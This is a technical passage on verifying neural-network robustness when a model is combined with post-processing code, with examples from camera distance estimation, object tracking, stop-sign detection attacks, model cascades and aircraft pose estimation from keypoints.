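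Goubault and Putot fix this by adding a term for the jump. Their analyser finds the inputs that could take different branches with and without the error, here those between 2 − u and 2, and bounds the difference between the branches on those inputs alone. The added term is −2 in this example, and would be zero for a program whose branches meet at the boundary. In slides with the same title, Goubault and Putot (2015) note that the method applies to uncertain inputs, not only to rounding errors.

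Goubault and Putot cite an F-22 fighter that almost crashed in 2007 because of such a jump. The plane had crossed the international date line, and its software had a discontinuity in how it treated dates.

Campion and colleagues' proof system has a similar requirement for branches. Its rule treats an if/else as a choice between two programs and requires an explicit bound on how much joining their results can increase the distance between outputs.

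Joining needs only one analysis of each branch, but it discards the link between an input and the branch it takes. For the braking test at 32 metres, the joined result is "0 or 1", which is true but rules out neither outcome. An alternative is to compare every pair of paths through the program, which can also reveal the inputs that cause the largest jump. However, the number of pairs grows quickly. Ten independent branches in a row give 1,024 paths and more than half a million pairs.

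Analysing branches one at a time can also fail to show that a program is robust when the program as a whole is. *A non-local method for robustness analysis of floating point programs* (2012) addresses this problem for Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, where a small change can alter the order in which the algorithm visits the nodes. The method first proves that the computed distances are Lipschitz for any fixed order, then separately bounds the effect of using a different order.

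Splitting the set of allowed images, as in branch-and-bound, keeps more information, and perhaps none of the smaller sets allows a width above 45 pixels. But halving the range of each of n inputs produces 2ⁿ pieces, or 1,024 for ten inputs and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. When it divides work among processors, the network verifier described in *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) by default splits input ranges only for problems with at most ten inputs.

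For larger problems, the verifier splits the problem into cases based on the choices inside the computation. If a step takes the larger of a and b, a is at least b in one case, and b is at least a in the other. Each case is simpler, but n undecided choices can produce 2ⁿ cases.

A verifier can treat a hard threshold in the same way. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) extended an earlier version of Marabou to networks whose units output only −1 or 1, depending on the sign of their input. Before splitting on the sign, the verifier can enclose both flat pieces and the jump between them in a trapezoid. This enclosure is sound and keeps the problem linear, but it also contains values between −1 and 1, which the unit never outputs.

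With a binary variable, the solver makes the choice as part of its search. For the threshold of 32 metres, let b be 1 if the car brakes and 0 if it doesn't. Since the width w lies between 32 and 48 pixels, two inequalities are enough:

w − 45 ≤ 13b and w − 45 ≥ −13(1 − b).

If b is 0, the first inequality forces w to be at most 45. If b is 1, the second forces w to be at least 45. At exactly 45, the inequalities allow both values of b, which is a harmless over-approximation. The solver then looks for an allowed image with b = 1. If it proves that none exists, the decision is certified.

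The encoding is small, but each binary variable can double the size of the search. Wu and colleagues offer this option through a commercial solver because it sometimes succeeds where their own search is slow, and their search sometimes succeeds where the solver is slow. They can encode piecewise-linear steps exactly, but they over-approximate other nonlinear steps.

Whichever option the analyser uses, it may run out of time and return "unknown". On one of Wu and colleagues' test problems, an early version of Marabou timed out after an hour, while version 2.0 proved the same property of the same network in about four minutes.

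### Decoding with an error-correcting code

In some classifiers, each class has a codeword, a string of bits that the model learns to predict. The post-processing then chooses the class whose codeword is nearest to the predicted bits, rather than the class with the largest score. As in a majority vote, a few wrong bits need not change the answer.

*Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes* (Dietterich and Bakiri, 1995) gives the margin condition for bits. If every two codewords differ in at least d positions, the decoder can correct up to (d − 1)/2 wrong bits, rounded down. The paper's 15-bit code for the ten digits has d = 7 and corrects up to three errors. The usual scheme, with one output per class, has d = 2 and corrects none.

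Zhang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *HiER-BLS*, derive a condition for models that output real numbers instead of bits. Their model computes a list of features a, then multiplies it by a matrix of trained weights W to get L outputs. Suppose errors move the features by at most εₐ and the weights by at most ε_W. The theorem limits the resulting movement of the output, divided by √L, to

r = [εₐ‖W‖ + (‖a‖ + εₐ)ε_W] / √L.

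Here ‖a‖ is the length of the feature list, and ‖W‖ is the most the matrix can stretch any list. The first term covers feature errors passing through the original weights, and the second covers weight errors acting on the disturbed features.

The decoding margin ρ is the distance, also divided by √L, from the actual output to the nearest point where another codeword is equally close. If r < ρ, the decoded class can't change.

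An older condition took half the distance between the output's codeword and its nearest rival, then subtracted the distance between the output and its own codeword. This can be far too strict. Suppose codewords of 1s and −1s differ in half their positions, and the model outputs three times the correct codeword. Half the distance between codewords is then about 0.71 and the output is 2 away from its own codeword, so the older condition certifies nothing. But the exact margin, which is the distance from the output to the nearest decision boundary, is about 2.12, so any r below that is safe.

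Zhang and colleagues intended the theorem for weight errors, such as those from imprecise memory chips. It would also cover a change to the input if a separate certificate limited how far that change could move the features.

The experiments added random noise to the trained weights of image classifiers on four datasets and varied the code length. Accuracy without noise soon levelled off as the codes got longer, but accuracy under the strongest noise kept improving over a wider range of lengths. The longer codes beat the usual one-output-per-class scheme on all four datasets, although the shortest code for handwritten digits did worse under strong noise. These tests measured accuracy, not how often r was smaller than ρ, so they don't show how many predictions the theorem would certify.

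## What is lost when the model is judged alone?

A certificate for the model alone can make a safe system look unsafe, because it leaves out how the model's outputs change together. It can also make an unsafe system look safe, because post-processing may magnify a small change or depend on something the certificate doesn't cover.

### Edges that move together

With the brakes set to come on below 32 metres, the camera's decision not to brake was not certified, because the certificate allows the left edge to move 4 pixels left while the right edge moves 4 pixels right, which reduces the estimate to 30 metres. Many changes to an image don't move the edges in opposite directions. If a change makes the whole vehicle appear 4 pixels further right, the edges move to 304 and 344, but the width stays at 40 pixels and the estimate at 36 metres.

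Suppose a verifier also proves that the width itself moves by at most 2 pixels. The width is then between 38 and 42 pixels, so the distance is between 1440/42 ≈ 34.3 and 1440/38 ≈ 37.9 metres, and no allowed image can trigger the brakes at 32 metres. The verifier could not prove this from the separate limits alone, because they allow the pair 296 and 344.

If we plot the left edge's movement against the right edge's, the separate limits form a square 8 pixels wide. The limit on the width rules out two opposite corners, which make up 56% of the square and contain the pairs of movements that give 30 and 45 metres.

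How much the separate limits loosen the bound on the system's output depends on the post-processing. They loosen it a lot here because the distance depends on the difference between the edges. If the code used the vehicle's midpoint instead, the separate limits would not loosen the bound, since the midpoint moves by 4 pixels when both edges shift together by 4.

To get the tighter limit, a verifier can treat "right edge minus left edge" as the output to bound, just as one can bound the gap between the scores for "car" and "van". It also has to keep track of how both edges depend on the image. Plain interval arithmetic would add 4 and 4 and return 8 again. (The same choice between joint and separate limits comes up for models that locate several keypoints on an object.)

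### Loss along a chain of worst cases

Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, measured how this kind of pessimism builds up over many steps. A state space model reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a hidden state forward. They trained two small state space models on a day of stock-market order data and bounded how far the output of each block of layers can move, whatever the input. In the proof, they followed the change through the block stage by stage, assuming the worst case at each stage and ignoring the dependence between that stage's inputs.

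To estimate how much each stage lost, they divided the proven limit after that stage by the largest change that random perturbations produced there. These are the ratios for one block:

| Stage | Proven limit ÷ largest change found |
|---|---|
| Input to the recurrent part | 8.2 |
| Weights that control how the input enters the state | 134 |
| Value towards which the state moves | 537 |
| Hidden state | 15,400 |
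| Readout of the state | 324,000 |
| Output of the block | 46.5 million |

The ratios overstate the looseness, because random perturbations rarely produce the worst case. Attacks that searched for it found larger changes at the output. Even so, for the smallest perturbation tested, the proven limits were between 306,000 and 3.2 million times the changes the attacks found.

The stages are mostly learned layers, so the figures don't apply to ordinary post-processing code. But the camera's two divisions lost precision for a similar reason, when the product rule combined slopes from two different widths.

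Most of the loss came from covering every possible input at once, rather than from chaining the stages. Humphries and Midgley also followed the change through the same stages around one known input at a time. For input changes of up to 0.0001, that bound was at most 12.7 times what the attacks found. The slope of the camera's division likewise has a finite limit only over a restricted range of widths.

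### The same 8 pixels at 144 metres

The same division can create false security, because the pixel bound alone doesn't show how large the error in distance can be. A vehicle that appears 10 pixels wide is 144 metres away. If the certificate allows each edge to move by up to 4 pixels, the width lies between 2 and 18 pixels, and the estimated distance between 80 and 720 metres. If it allowed 5 pixels, the width could reach zero and the distance would have no upper limit.

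Whether such an error does harm depends on the next step. It doesn't affect a rule that brakes below 32 metres, because every distance from 80 to 720 metres is above that threshold. This decision is therefore certified, unlike the one for the nearer vehicle. But if the code also calculates closing speed from frames a tenth of a second apart, a drop in the estimate from 144 to 80 metres between two frames gives 640 metres per second.

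### Inputs that the certificate doesn't cover

So far the post-processing has read only the two edges. In many systems it also reads the raw image, a second sensor or model, or a value stored from earlier. By Reed and Pierce's theorem, the result moves by at most r₁s₁ + r₂s₂ + …, with one term for each input. The model's certificate supplies only s₁. If the result depends on another input with no known limit on how far it can move, the sum gives no bound.

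Suppose the code averages the camera's distance with a radar's. As long as the radar reading stays at 36 metres, the camera's range of 30 to 45 metres gives an average between 33 and 40.5 metres. But a false radar reading of 10 metres pulls the average down to 23 metres, which is below the 25-metre threshold and triggers the brakes even though the image hasn't changed. A proof that the radar reading moves by at most 3 metres would rule this out, because the average would then stay between 31.5 and 42 metres.

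*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five designs that combine the two sensors against eight kinds of camera disturbance and three kinds of radar disturbance. The second sensor did not by itself make the systems robust, as disturbed images still badly degraded object detection and depth estimates. Disturbed radar data did less damage, partly because the designs rely mainly on the camera and partly because they discard or give less weight to radar readings that seem unreliable.

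An extra input, such as GPS, can also protect the system. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, placed printed patterns in a driving simulator to make three driving systems stop or swerve. They designed the patterns against the image model alone, then ran each system with its code unchanged. In two of the systems, the model predicts points on the path ahead. If those points lead too far from the next GPS target, the code ignores them and steers towards the target.

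Some patterns misled the model, but the rest of the system overruled it. Attacks meant to stop the car often worked on several systems, while attacks on the steering had to be tailored more to each system. The protection depends on a correct GPS position, which the attacker in this study could not alter. Wong and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPS rules of this kind caused errors in ordinary driving.

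Stored values are harder to deal with because they carry the effects of earlier inputs forward. An object tracker, for example, links detections from frame to frame and estimates each object's velocity. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) studied a tracker that starts following an object after 6 frames with a detection and drops it after 60 frames (two seconds of video) without one. An attack that only erases the detector's box has to succeed on 60 frames in a row to be sure of removing the object. The paper put the required success rate at over 98%. No attack at the time came near that rate, so those attacks were less dangerous to the tracker than their scores against the detector suggested.

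The tracker's memory also made a much shorter attack possible. Jia and colleagues erased the real box and made the detector output a similar one, shifted slightly in a chosen direction. The shift was small enough that the tracker still matched the box to the same object, computed a false velocity, and predicted movement away from the object's real position. When the detections returned to normal, the real vehicle no longer matched its own track. The vehicle could go untracked for 6 frames, and the false track could last for 60.

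In tests on 20 recorded video clips, this attack needed two to three frames on average. With three frames it succeeded almost every time, while the attack that only erased the box succeeded at most 25% of the time. A certificate for the current frame can't rule this out, because it doesn't limit the velocity that the tracker stored from earlier frames.

### Stop signs that the detector misses

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) followed detection errors through to the car's motion. They printed stop signs with patterns from three published attacks, filmed them from 4 to 45 metres away, and measured how often four detectors found the signs at each distance. A driving simulator dropped detections to match the measured rates and passed the rest to a tracker, a planner and a controller.

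The attacks hid the sign from the detector in 5% to 71% of cases, depending on the attack and the detector, and in about 45% on average. But the car never crossed the stop line in ten runs for each attack at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour. The attacks worked mostly at long range, and the tracker was always tracking the sign before the car reached its braking distance. For example, a car at 30 miles per hour needs about 15 metres to stop, and under one of the attacks the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres.

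Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks for the distances at which a missed detection could still prevent the car from stopping in time. The table gives each result before and after the redesign, with the highest speed they tested for that detector:

| Detector | Success at all distances | Success at the critical distances | Runs past the stop line |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 71.2% → 87.8% | 33.1% → 84.6% | 0% → 100% at 25 mph |
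| YOLOv3 | 53.3% → 70.4% | 33.8% → 65.6% | 0% → 100% at 30 mph |
| YOLOv5 | 41.0% → 62.3% | 26.6% → 57.4% | 0% → 100% at 35 mph |

Raising the detector's overall error rate by about 20 percentage points made the car go from always stopping to never stopping. A slower car can brake later, so the attack has to keep working closer to the sign. At 25 miles per hour, the redesigned attacks succeeded in only 40% of runs against YOLOv3 and 10% against YOLOv5.

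The rest of the system affected the outcome as much as the detector did. With one set of tracker settings and a speed of 35 miles per hour, the original attack on YOLOv5 made the car run the stop sign in half the runs when it braked at 3.4 metres per second squared, and in none when it braked at 6.0. Published attacks did not always fail at the system level. A T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians led to collisions in about 47% of runs before any redesign.

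Later work has found similar gaps in real products and vehicles. Commercial systems that show traffic signs to the driver often keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it, according to *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024). An attack that hides a sign must therefore succeed whenever the system could detect the sign. The same memory should make it easier to get the system to report a false sign, since one false detection would persist.

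*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) added disturbances to the live sensor data of a full-scale vehicle as it drove. Some disturbances that caused only small average errors in offline tests led to driving failures, while others that strongly affected the model's scores had little visible effect on the driving.

### Two models in a row

When a system contains several models, testing each one alone can hide how they affect each other. *Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs* (Hagbe, Gounou and Zimé, 2026) presents a crop insurance system that uses farmers' photos of maize. The first model estimates the chance that a crop is damaged. If that chance is 50% or more, a second model examines the photo and classifies the cause as drought or weeds.

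The second model is fragile by itself. When Hagbe and colleagues added strong noise directly to its images, its F1 score for drought fell from 0.893 to 0.570. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. When they added the noise only to the first model's copy of each photo, the score stayed at 0.893 because the second model still received a clean copy. When they added noise to both copies, the score was 0.569.

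This protection works only if there is a clean copy. Noise from a cheap phone camera enters when the farmer takes the photo, so the second model would normally receive the noise too.

The system also got worse while the second model's drought score stayed the same. The second model has no "healthy" output, so every healthy crop that reaches it is wrongly diagnosed as damaged. This happened to 55% of healthy crops with clean images and to 79% when the first model's images were noisy. The drought score didn't change because Hagbe and colleagues computed it on all the truly damaged crops, regardless of which photos the first model had passed on.

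In other systems, a fairly robust model doesn't help because the system doesn't use it when needed. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann, 2026) tests image classifiers in which a small model answers if its confidence is at least 0.7 and otherwise passes the image to a large model. With mild noise on images from ten classes, the large model was right 84% of the time and the small one 67%. But the noise also corrupted the small model's confidence scores, so the system often failed to pass on images that needed the large model. Mitra and colleagues estimate that this lowered accuracy by about 19 percentage points.

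In another test, image quality was reduced gradually over 30 frames. The system passed fewer images to the large model and relied more on the small model's answers. Its answers changed less often from frame to frame, which looks like robustness, but accuracy fell from 92% to between 80% and 85%.

### When the component does predict the system

A component's stability can still be a good guide to the whole system's when the later steps are simple. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six models that turn an image into an embedding, which other programs use for tasks such as classification. They altered images in nine common ways, including compression, blur and changes in brightness. For each image and type of change, they found the smallest ball containing the embeddings of all the altered copies. Its radius is 0 if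 the embedding never changes and 1 if the embeddings spread evenly in all directions.

The accuracy of classifiers built on the embeddings fell roughly linearly as the radius grew. A line fitted to half the images predicted accuracy on the other half with little error. The drops varied widely. For one classifier with an accuracy of 68.4% on unaltered images, a change in contrast lowered accuracy by 1.1 percentage points and a glass-like blur lowered it by 9.4. Errors in depth estimates also varied roughly linearly with the radius.

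These programs read only the embedding and have no memory, second sensor or rule that can override the model's output. That may be why the relation is much simpler than in the driving systems. The relation describes averages over everyday changes, with five strengths sampled for each type. A particular image's class could still flip at a small radius if its embedding lay close to the boundary between two classes, so the fitted line can't replace a margin condition.

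### The case for testing the component

Testing a whole system is expensive. Wang and colleagues used a simulator because road tests are costly, slow and risky, and cover few rare situations. *AD²* (2026), which attacked two complete driving systems, also used a simulator because of cost. Wong and colleagues point out that some earlier researchers had to build the vehicle, its software and even the test course. Those researchers' results apply to one car in one place, and other groups can't easily repeat them.

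A result for the whole system can also become invalid when someone changes a setting, as the effect of braking strength on the stop-sign runs shows. But the camera's certificate still holds if an engineer moves the braking threshold from 25 to 32 metres.

Engineers can also test a component before the rest of the system exists. If they have to choose a camera model before anyone has written the braking code, they can only compare the models themselves. They can then put the results to several uses. Liu and colleagues measured the radius without labels and used it for both classification and depth estimation, although fitting the line for a new task requires some labelled images.

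Separate tests also help locate a fault. Hagbe and colleagues scored their second model on all damaged crops so that the first model's routing mistakes wouldn't affect the result.

A component test is more useful if its designers know which errors affect later stages. The original attack on YOLOv2 made the stop sign look easy to hide, with a success rate of 71.2% over all distances, but the rate was only 33.1% at the distances where the car still had to decide. For the camera, it is more useful to certify the change in width, which a verifier can bound without running the braking code.

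## Can a requirement on the system be turned into a requirement on the model?

An engineer often starts from a requirement on the system's output and has to work out the corresponding requirement on the model. Suppose the camera's distance estimate, currently 36 metres, has to stay within 4 metres of that value. An estimate between 32 and 40 metres needs a width between 1440/40 = 36 and 1440/32 = 45 pixels, so the current width of 40 pixels may shrink by up to 4 pixels or grow by up to 5. This is a joint specification, meaning a requirement on several model outputs together, because it limits the difference between the two edges but not their individual positions.

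Many verifiers can only check a separate limit for each output, so the engineer has to divide the allowed change in width between the two edges. If each edge may move by at most 2 pixels, the width changes by at most 4 and the estimate stays within its tolerance. Separate limits also rule out some harmless images, such as one that moves both edges 3 pixels to the right and leaves the width unchanged.

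Researchers have worked through the same problem for systems that estimate an aircraft's pose (its position and rotation) from an image. A neural network finds keypoints in the image, such as runway corners, whose real positions the engineers know. The post-processing then searches for the pose that would make those points appear where the network found them, a geometric fit called Perspective-n-Point (PnP).

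### Requiring that no keypoint moves

In *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation* (2023), Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues verified only the network. The network is part of a Boeing prototype that estimates the pose of a landing aircraft from 16 points on the runway: the four corners and twelve points on the painted markings. For each point, the network produces a heatmap that scores how likely each pixel is to be that point. The highest-scoring pixel becomes the keypoint.

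The requirement was that every keypoint stay on exactly the same pixel. The pose is fitted from the keypoints alone, so proving this invariance also proves that the pose does not change.

Kouvaros and colleagues tested 20 images, with a limit of three hours for each proof. Eighteen were robust to brightness changes of up to 0.0005, and 16 were robust to changes of up to 0.05. Independent noise on every pixel was much harder. The verifier proved all 20 images robust to noise of up to 0.00000001, but at 0.001 it proved none, found counterexamples for 8 and ran out of time on the other 12. The network did better when the noise affected only small neighbourhoods around the keypoints.

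They concluded that the network is likely to introduce errors into the pose estimate. But a counterexample shows only that some keypoint moved by at least one pixel, and they did not analyse how such a movement affects the fitted pose. The movement could matter because the network works on images shrunk from 4000 × 3096 pixels to 112 × 112, so one heatmap pixel covers about 36 × 28 pixels of the original photo.

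### From pose tolerances to pixel tolerances

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods*, started from a tolerance on the pose instead. Their system estimates a parked airliner's pose relative to the camera from 23 keypoints on the aircraft's surface. The base tolerance is 10 degrees for each of three angles, 4 metres along two axes and 20 metres along the third. They measure errors from the correct pose, not from the current estimate, so a successful proof would show that the estimate is roughly right as well as stable.

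The allowed images are all the weighted averages of an original photo and altered copies of it, such as copies with a vehicle or a person pasted in. They therefore include the pasted vehicle at every degree of transparency, but not the same vehicle parked somewhere else. Weighted averages can also represent a range of brightness or contrast, though not movement of the aircraft or the camera.

To get from the pose to the keypoints, Luo and colleagues linearised the fit. PnP picks the pose ξ that minimises G(ξ, v), the total squared error between the detected keypoints v and the positions that the pose predicts for them. At the minimum, the slope of G is zero in every pose direction. If the keypoints move slightly, by δv, the pose has to shift by some δξ to bring the slope back to zero. To a first approximation,

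δξ = M δv, where M = −(G_ξξ)⁻¹ G_ξv.

Here G_ξξ contains the second derivatives of G with respect to the pose, and G_ξv contains the mixed derivatives with respect to the pose and the keypoints. M has six rows, one for each number in the pose, and 46 columns, two for each of the 23 keypoints. M plays the same role as the camera's slope of 0.9 metres per pixel.

Keypoint errors are allowed if every component of M δv stays within its tolerance. Each of the six tolerances gives a pair of linear inequalities, so the allowed errors form a polytope, a shape with flat faces. Like the limit on the camera's width, this is a joint specification, because one keypoint may move further if the others compensate.

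The available verifiers couldn't check dependencies between keypoints, so Luo and colleagues looked for the largest box inside the polytope. The box gives each coordinate j its own limit dⱼ. In the worst case, all 46 errors push the pose in the same direction. The box therefore fits inside the polytope if, for each pose component i with tolerance εᵢ,

|Mᵢ,₁| d₁ + |Mᵢ,₂| d₂ + … + |Mᵢ,₄₆| d₄₆ ≤ εᵢ.

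An optimiser chooses whole-pixel limits that make both the box's volume and its shortest side large. Keypoints with less influence on the pose get larger limits. For the camera, the condition is 0.9d₁ + 0.9d₂ ≤ 4, and the best whole-pixel limit is again 2 pixels for each edge.

The last step turns the limits into a classification problem. Luo and colleagues divided each heatmap into patches whose size depends on the limit. For example, a limit of 3 pixels gives patches 7 pixels wide, with one patch centred on the correct position. They replaced the network's final layers with a step that averages the scores in each patch and picks the patch with the highest average. The patches act as classes, so an ordinary verifier can check that the correct patch has the highest average for every allowed image.

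This replacement gives the same answer as the original layers if every heatmap is symmetrical around a single peak. Luo and colleagues checked about 7,000 images and found that their heatmaps mostly had this shape. That is good evidence for typical images, but it doesn't prove that the heatmap has this shape for every blend the certificate covers.

### What a pass and a failure mean

The table gives the share of images that the method verified for the smaller of two networks, which takes 64 × 64 pixel images. It includes only images that gave an acceptable pose before they were altered.

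| Altered copies in the blend | Base tolerance | 1.5 × base tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Two, with objects beside the aircraft | 55.0% | 88.5% |
| Four, with objects beside the aircraft | 55.3% | 85.5% |
| Two, with objects overlapping the aircraft | 42.2% | 74.1% |
| Four, with objects overlapping the aircraft | 28.0% | 50.4% |
| Brightness changed by up to 2 levels out of 255 | 56.0% | 88.5% |
| Contrast changed by up to 1% | 56.0% | 87.4% |

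Objects beside the aircraft made little difference however many copies there were, which suggests that the network's output mostly doesn't depend on the background. The method also verified about 94% of images on a network with about 12 million parameters, at the larger tolerance and with small blocks of random pixels added to the images. When the blocks covered keypoints, a proof took 26 minutes on average.

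A pass doesn't prove that the pose stays within its tolerance, because the box comes from a linearised fit. To see how often this matters, Luo and colleagues ran the real fit on 5,000 random corners of the box for each of 3,000 images. At a corner, every coordinate has its largest allowed error. At the base setting, 99.8978% of the corners gave a pose within tolerance, so about one in a thousand did not. They call this share "probabilistic soundness" and conclude that an image that passes is robust "with high probability".

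That probability refers to random corners of the box, not to images the system might receive. The box has 2⁴⁶ corners, or about 70 trillion. For any one pose component, the worst corner is the one where all 46 errors push the same way, and a random sample will almost certainly miss it. At most other corners the errors partly cancel. The failure rate near the worst corners could therefore be much higher than one in a thousand, and the method is not sound in the usual sense.

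A smaller box is safer but harder to verify. When Luo and colleagues shrank it by a factor of 1.5, the sampled share rose to 0.999993, but the share of verified images in the first row of the table fell from 55.0% to 16.9%.

An engineer can conclude even less from a failure, because the pose may still be well within its tolerance when the verifier reports a violation. Luo and colleagues also tested the other direction. They drew random pose errors within the tolerance, computed where the keypoints would appear, and checked whether all of them stayed inside the box. They did for only about 3 in 100,000 pose errors. A change in the aircraft's pose moves many keypoints together, often by more than their separate limits allow.

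The method still verifies 55% of images with so little room in the box, partly because the pose has six dimensions. A box with room for only 18% of the tolerance in each dimension would contain 0.18⁶ of the tolerable pose errors, or about 3 in 100,000. Pasting an object beside the aircraft presumably also moves the keypoints much less than a random pose error of up to 10 degrees and 20 metres does.

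### Checking all the keypoints together

Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, checked the polytope itself instead of the box. Their example is a 3 × 3 pixel image with two keypoints, one in the centre and one in the top-left corner. The joint requirement is that the four coordinate errors sum to between −1 and 1. Of the 81 ways to place the two keypoints, 30 satisfy it. The 2024 method would let the centre keypoint move one pixel left or right and keep the corner one fixed, which allows only 3 of the 30.

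The new method first computes an over-approximation of the heatmaps that the allowed images can produce. It then searches this set for a counterexample with a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Binary variables select one pixel in each heatmap as the keypoint. Other binary variables select at least one face of the polytope that the resulting errors must cross. Each selected pixel must also score at least as high as every pixel that the joint requirement could allow for that keypoint.

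If the program has no solution, the keypoint errors stay inside the polytope for every allowed image. If it has a solution, the result is "unknown", because the set of heatmaps is an over-approximation.

With 23 heatmaps of 64 × 64 pixels, the program starts with about 94,000 binary variables. Most pixels can never have the highest score, because their highest possible score is below another pixel's lowest possible score. At the base tolerance with four altered copies, removing these pixels left about 50 binary variables on average for objects beside the aircraft and about 800 for objects overlapping it. The method also works with the highest-scoring pixel directly, so it doesn't need the assumption that heatmaps are symmetrical.

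Luo and Liu compared the two methods on the same aircraft task. These are the results with one altered copy and the object beside the aircraft:

| Pose tolerance | Robust in testing | Verified with the joint limit | Verified with separate limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 100% | 99.5% | 47.5% |
| Half | 100% | 99.0% | 0% |
| One fifth | 100% | 71.6% | 0% |
| One tenth | 88.7% | 10.3% | 0% |

At the base tolerance, separate limits verified only about half of the images that the joint limit could verify, and at half the tolerance they verified none of them. The box may not explain all of this difference, since the older method also uses different final layers and a different kind of search. But the joint method's results show that the network was stable enough at half the tolerance, so the failures came from the way of checking it.

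For the testing column, Luo and Liu ran the network on 100 random blends for each photo and counted the photo as robust if all 100 passed. At a tenth of the tolerance, the true share lies somewhere between the verified 10.3% and the tested 88.7%. Luo and Liu attribute the gap to the over-approximated heatmaps, which matter more when the limits are tight. (The network itself was also near its limit there: only 97 of the 200 unaltered photos met the requirement.)

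Objects that overlap the aircraft widen the set of possible heatmaps and make verification harder. With four altered copies and the base tolerance, the joint method verified 51.6% of images and the older method verified 31.0%, while every image passed the test. The joint method averaged almost four minutes per image, and the older method just over one minute.

### The step that is still linear

Luo and Liu prove that their method is sound, but their theorem guarantees only that the keypoint errors lie in the polytope. The polytope comes from the linearised fit, so the pose error could exceed its tolerance even when the proof is correct.

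The camera's tangent fails in the same way when it is used to convert a tolerance in metres into one in pixels. At 0.9 metres per pixel, a tolerance of 4 metres corresponds to a 4.4-pixel reduction in width, to 35.6 pixels. At that width, the estimate is about 40.4 metres, which is outside the tolerance.

Removing the box may make this gap larger. The box kept every keypoint close to its correct position, where the linear approximation is most accurate. The polytope restricts only six combinations of the 46 coordinates. That leaves at least 40 independent directions in which the linearised fit predicts no change in the pose, so the keypoints can move in those directions until they reach the edge of the image. The prediction may be badly wrong that far out. The figure of 0.998978 was sampled at corners of the box, so it can't be reused for the polytope.

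One could repair the backward method by proving a limit on how far the real fit departs from the linear one and tightening the polytope by that amount. The second derivative gave such a limit for the camera. One could also skip the linear step and carry the possible keypoint positions forward through the real geometry.

### From keypoint sets to a worst-case pose error

Yang and Pavone (2023), in *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees*, work forward from detected keypoints to the poses of everyday objects on a table. They draw a disc or an ellipse around each detected keypoint and consider every pose that would put all the keypoints inside these regions. If the regions contain the true keypoints, this set of poses contains the true pose.

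They then look for the maximum distance between the system's estimate and any pose in the set. Finding it exactly is hard, so they relax the problem into a semidefinite program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard solvers handle well. The relaxed problem's answer is never below the true maximum. The calculation takes about 8 seconds and doesn't linearise the fit.

Yang and Pavone size the regions with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses calibration images with known keypoints. They score each calibration image by its worst keypoint error, adjusted for the network's confidence, and find a cut-off that about 90% of the scores don't exceed. The cut-off determines the regions for a new image, and these regions contain all of its true keypoints with a probability of at least 90%.

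The experiments used 200 images for calibration and 1,214 for testing, including the 200 calibration images. For each of eight objects, the set of poses contained the true pose in about 90% of cases, and in those cases the computed bound was larger than the actual error. However, some bounds were useless because, when the regions were large, the bound on rotation could reach 180 degrees, the largest possible error.

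The 90% coverage is an average over images and possible calibration sets, so the regions could miss the true keypoints much more often on one difficult kind of image. With only 200 calibration images, the long-run coverage also depends on which images were chosen, and will typically lie between about 86% and 94%.

The guarantee also requires the new image to be exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning that their order carries no information. Yang and Pavone point out that exchangeability typically fails when the calibration images are consecutive frames of one video. It would also fail if an attacker altered the new image. By contrast, Luo and Liu's certificates cover every blend of a few particular images, however unlikely, but they don't extend to a new photo.

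The choice between joint and separate limits also matters for statistical guarantees. Shaikewitz, Georgiou and Carlone (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Visual Object Pose Estimation*, consider ten keypoints whose regions each have a 90% chance of containing the true position. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten regions contain the true positions is only 35%, and for 23 keypoints it would be 9%. If nothing is known about how the errors depend on each other, there is no useful guarantee. This problem applies to regions calibrated one keypoint at a time. Shaikewitz, Georgiou and Carlone present it as a correction to Yang and Pavone, but Yang and Pavone avoid it by scoring each image by its worst keypoint.

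Shaikewitz and colleagues improve the geometric half of the method. Yang and Pavone use the same bound on position error in every direction. With a single camera, an object's distance is usually much less certain than its side-to-side position, so this bound has to be large enough for the worst direction. Shaikewitz and colleagues instead compute an ellipsoid, which can be long in one direction and narrow in the others. Their bounds on position were substantially smaller than those of earlier methods, and their bounds on rotation were competitive.

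The same geometry would also work with keypoint regions that come from a proof instead of statistics. If a verifier proved that every predicted keypoint stays within a stated distance of its true position for all allowed images, the same calculation would give a deterministic bound on the pose error for all of those images.

Aviation has its own way of comparing a forward bound with a system requirement. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) computes a "protection level" for an aircraft approaching a runway, which is a limit on the pose error that holds with a specified probability even if one keypoint is wrong and the system's fault check has missed it. The system compares the protection level with the alert limit, the largest error that is safe for the operation. If the protection level is higher, the system reports itself as unavailable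 and the aircraft relies on other instruments.

The fault check compares the detected keypoints with their expected positions under the estimated pose. It catches errors that don't fit any pose, but it can't catch keypoints that have all shifted exactly as they would if the aircraft were somewhere else. If any combination of keypoints could fail in any way, the protection level would be infinite. Bruvik and colleagues therefore consider only a list of specific faults, each with its own probability. They also linearise the fit and assume that ordinary errors are Gaussian.

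## Has an object detector been certified together with its post-processing?

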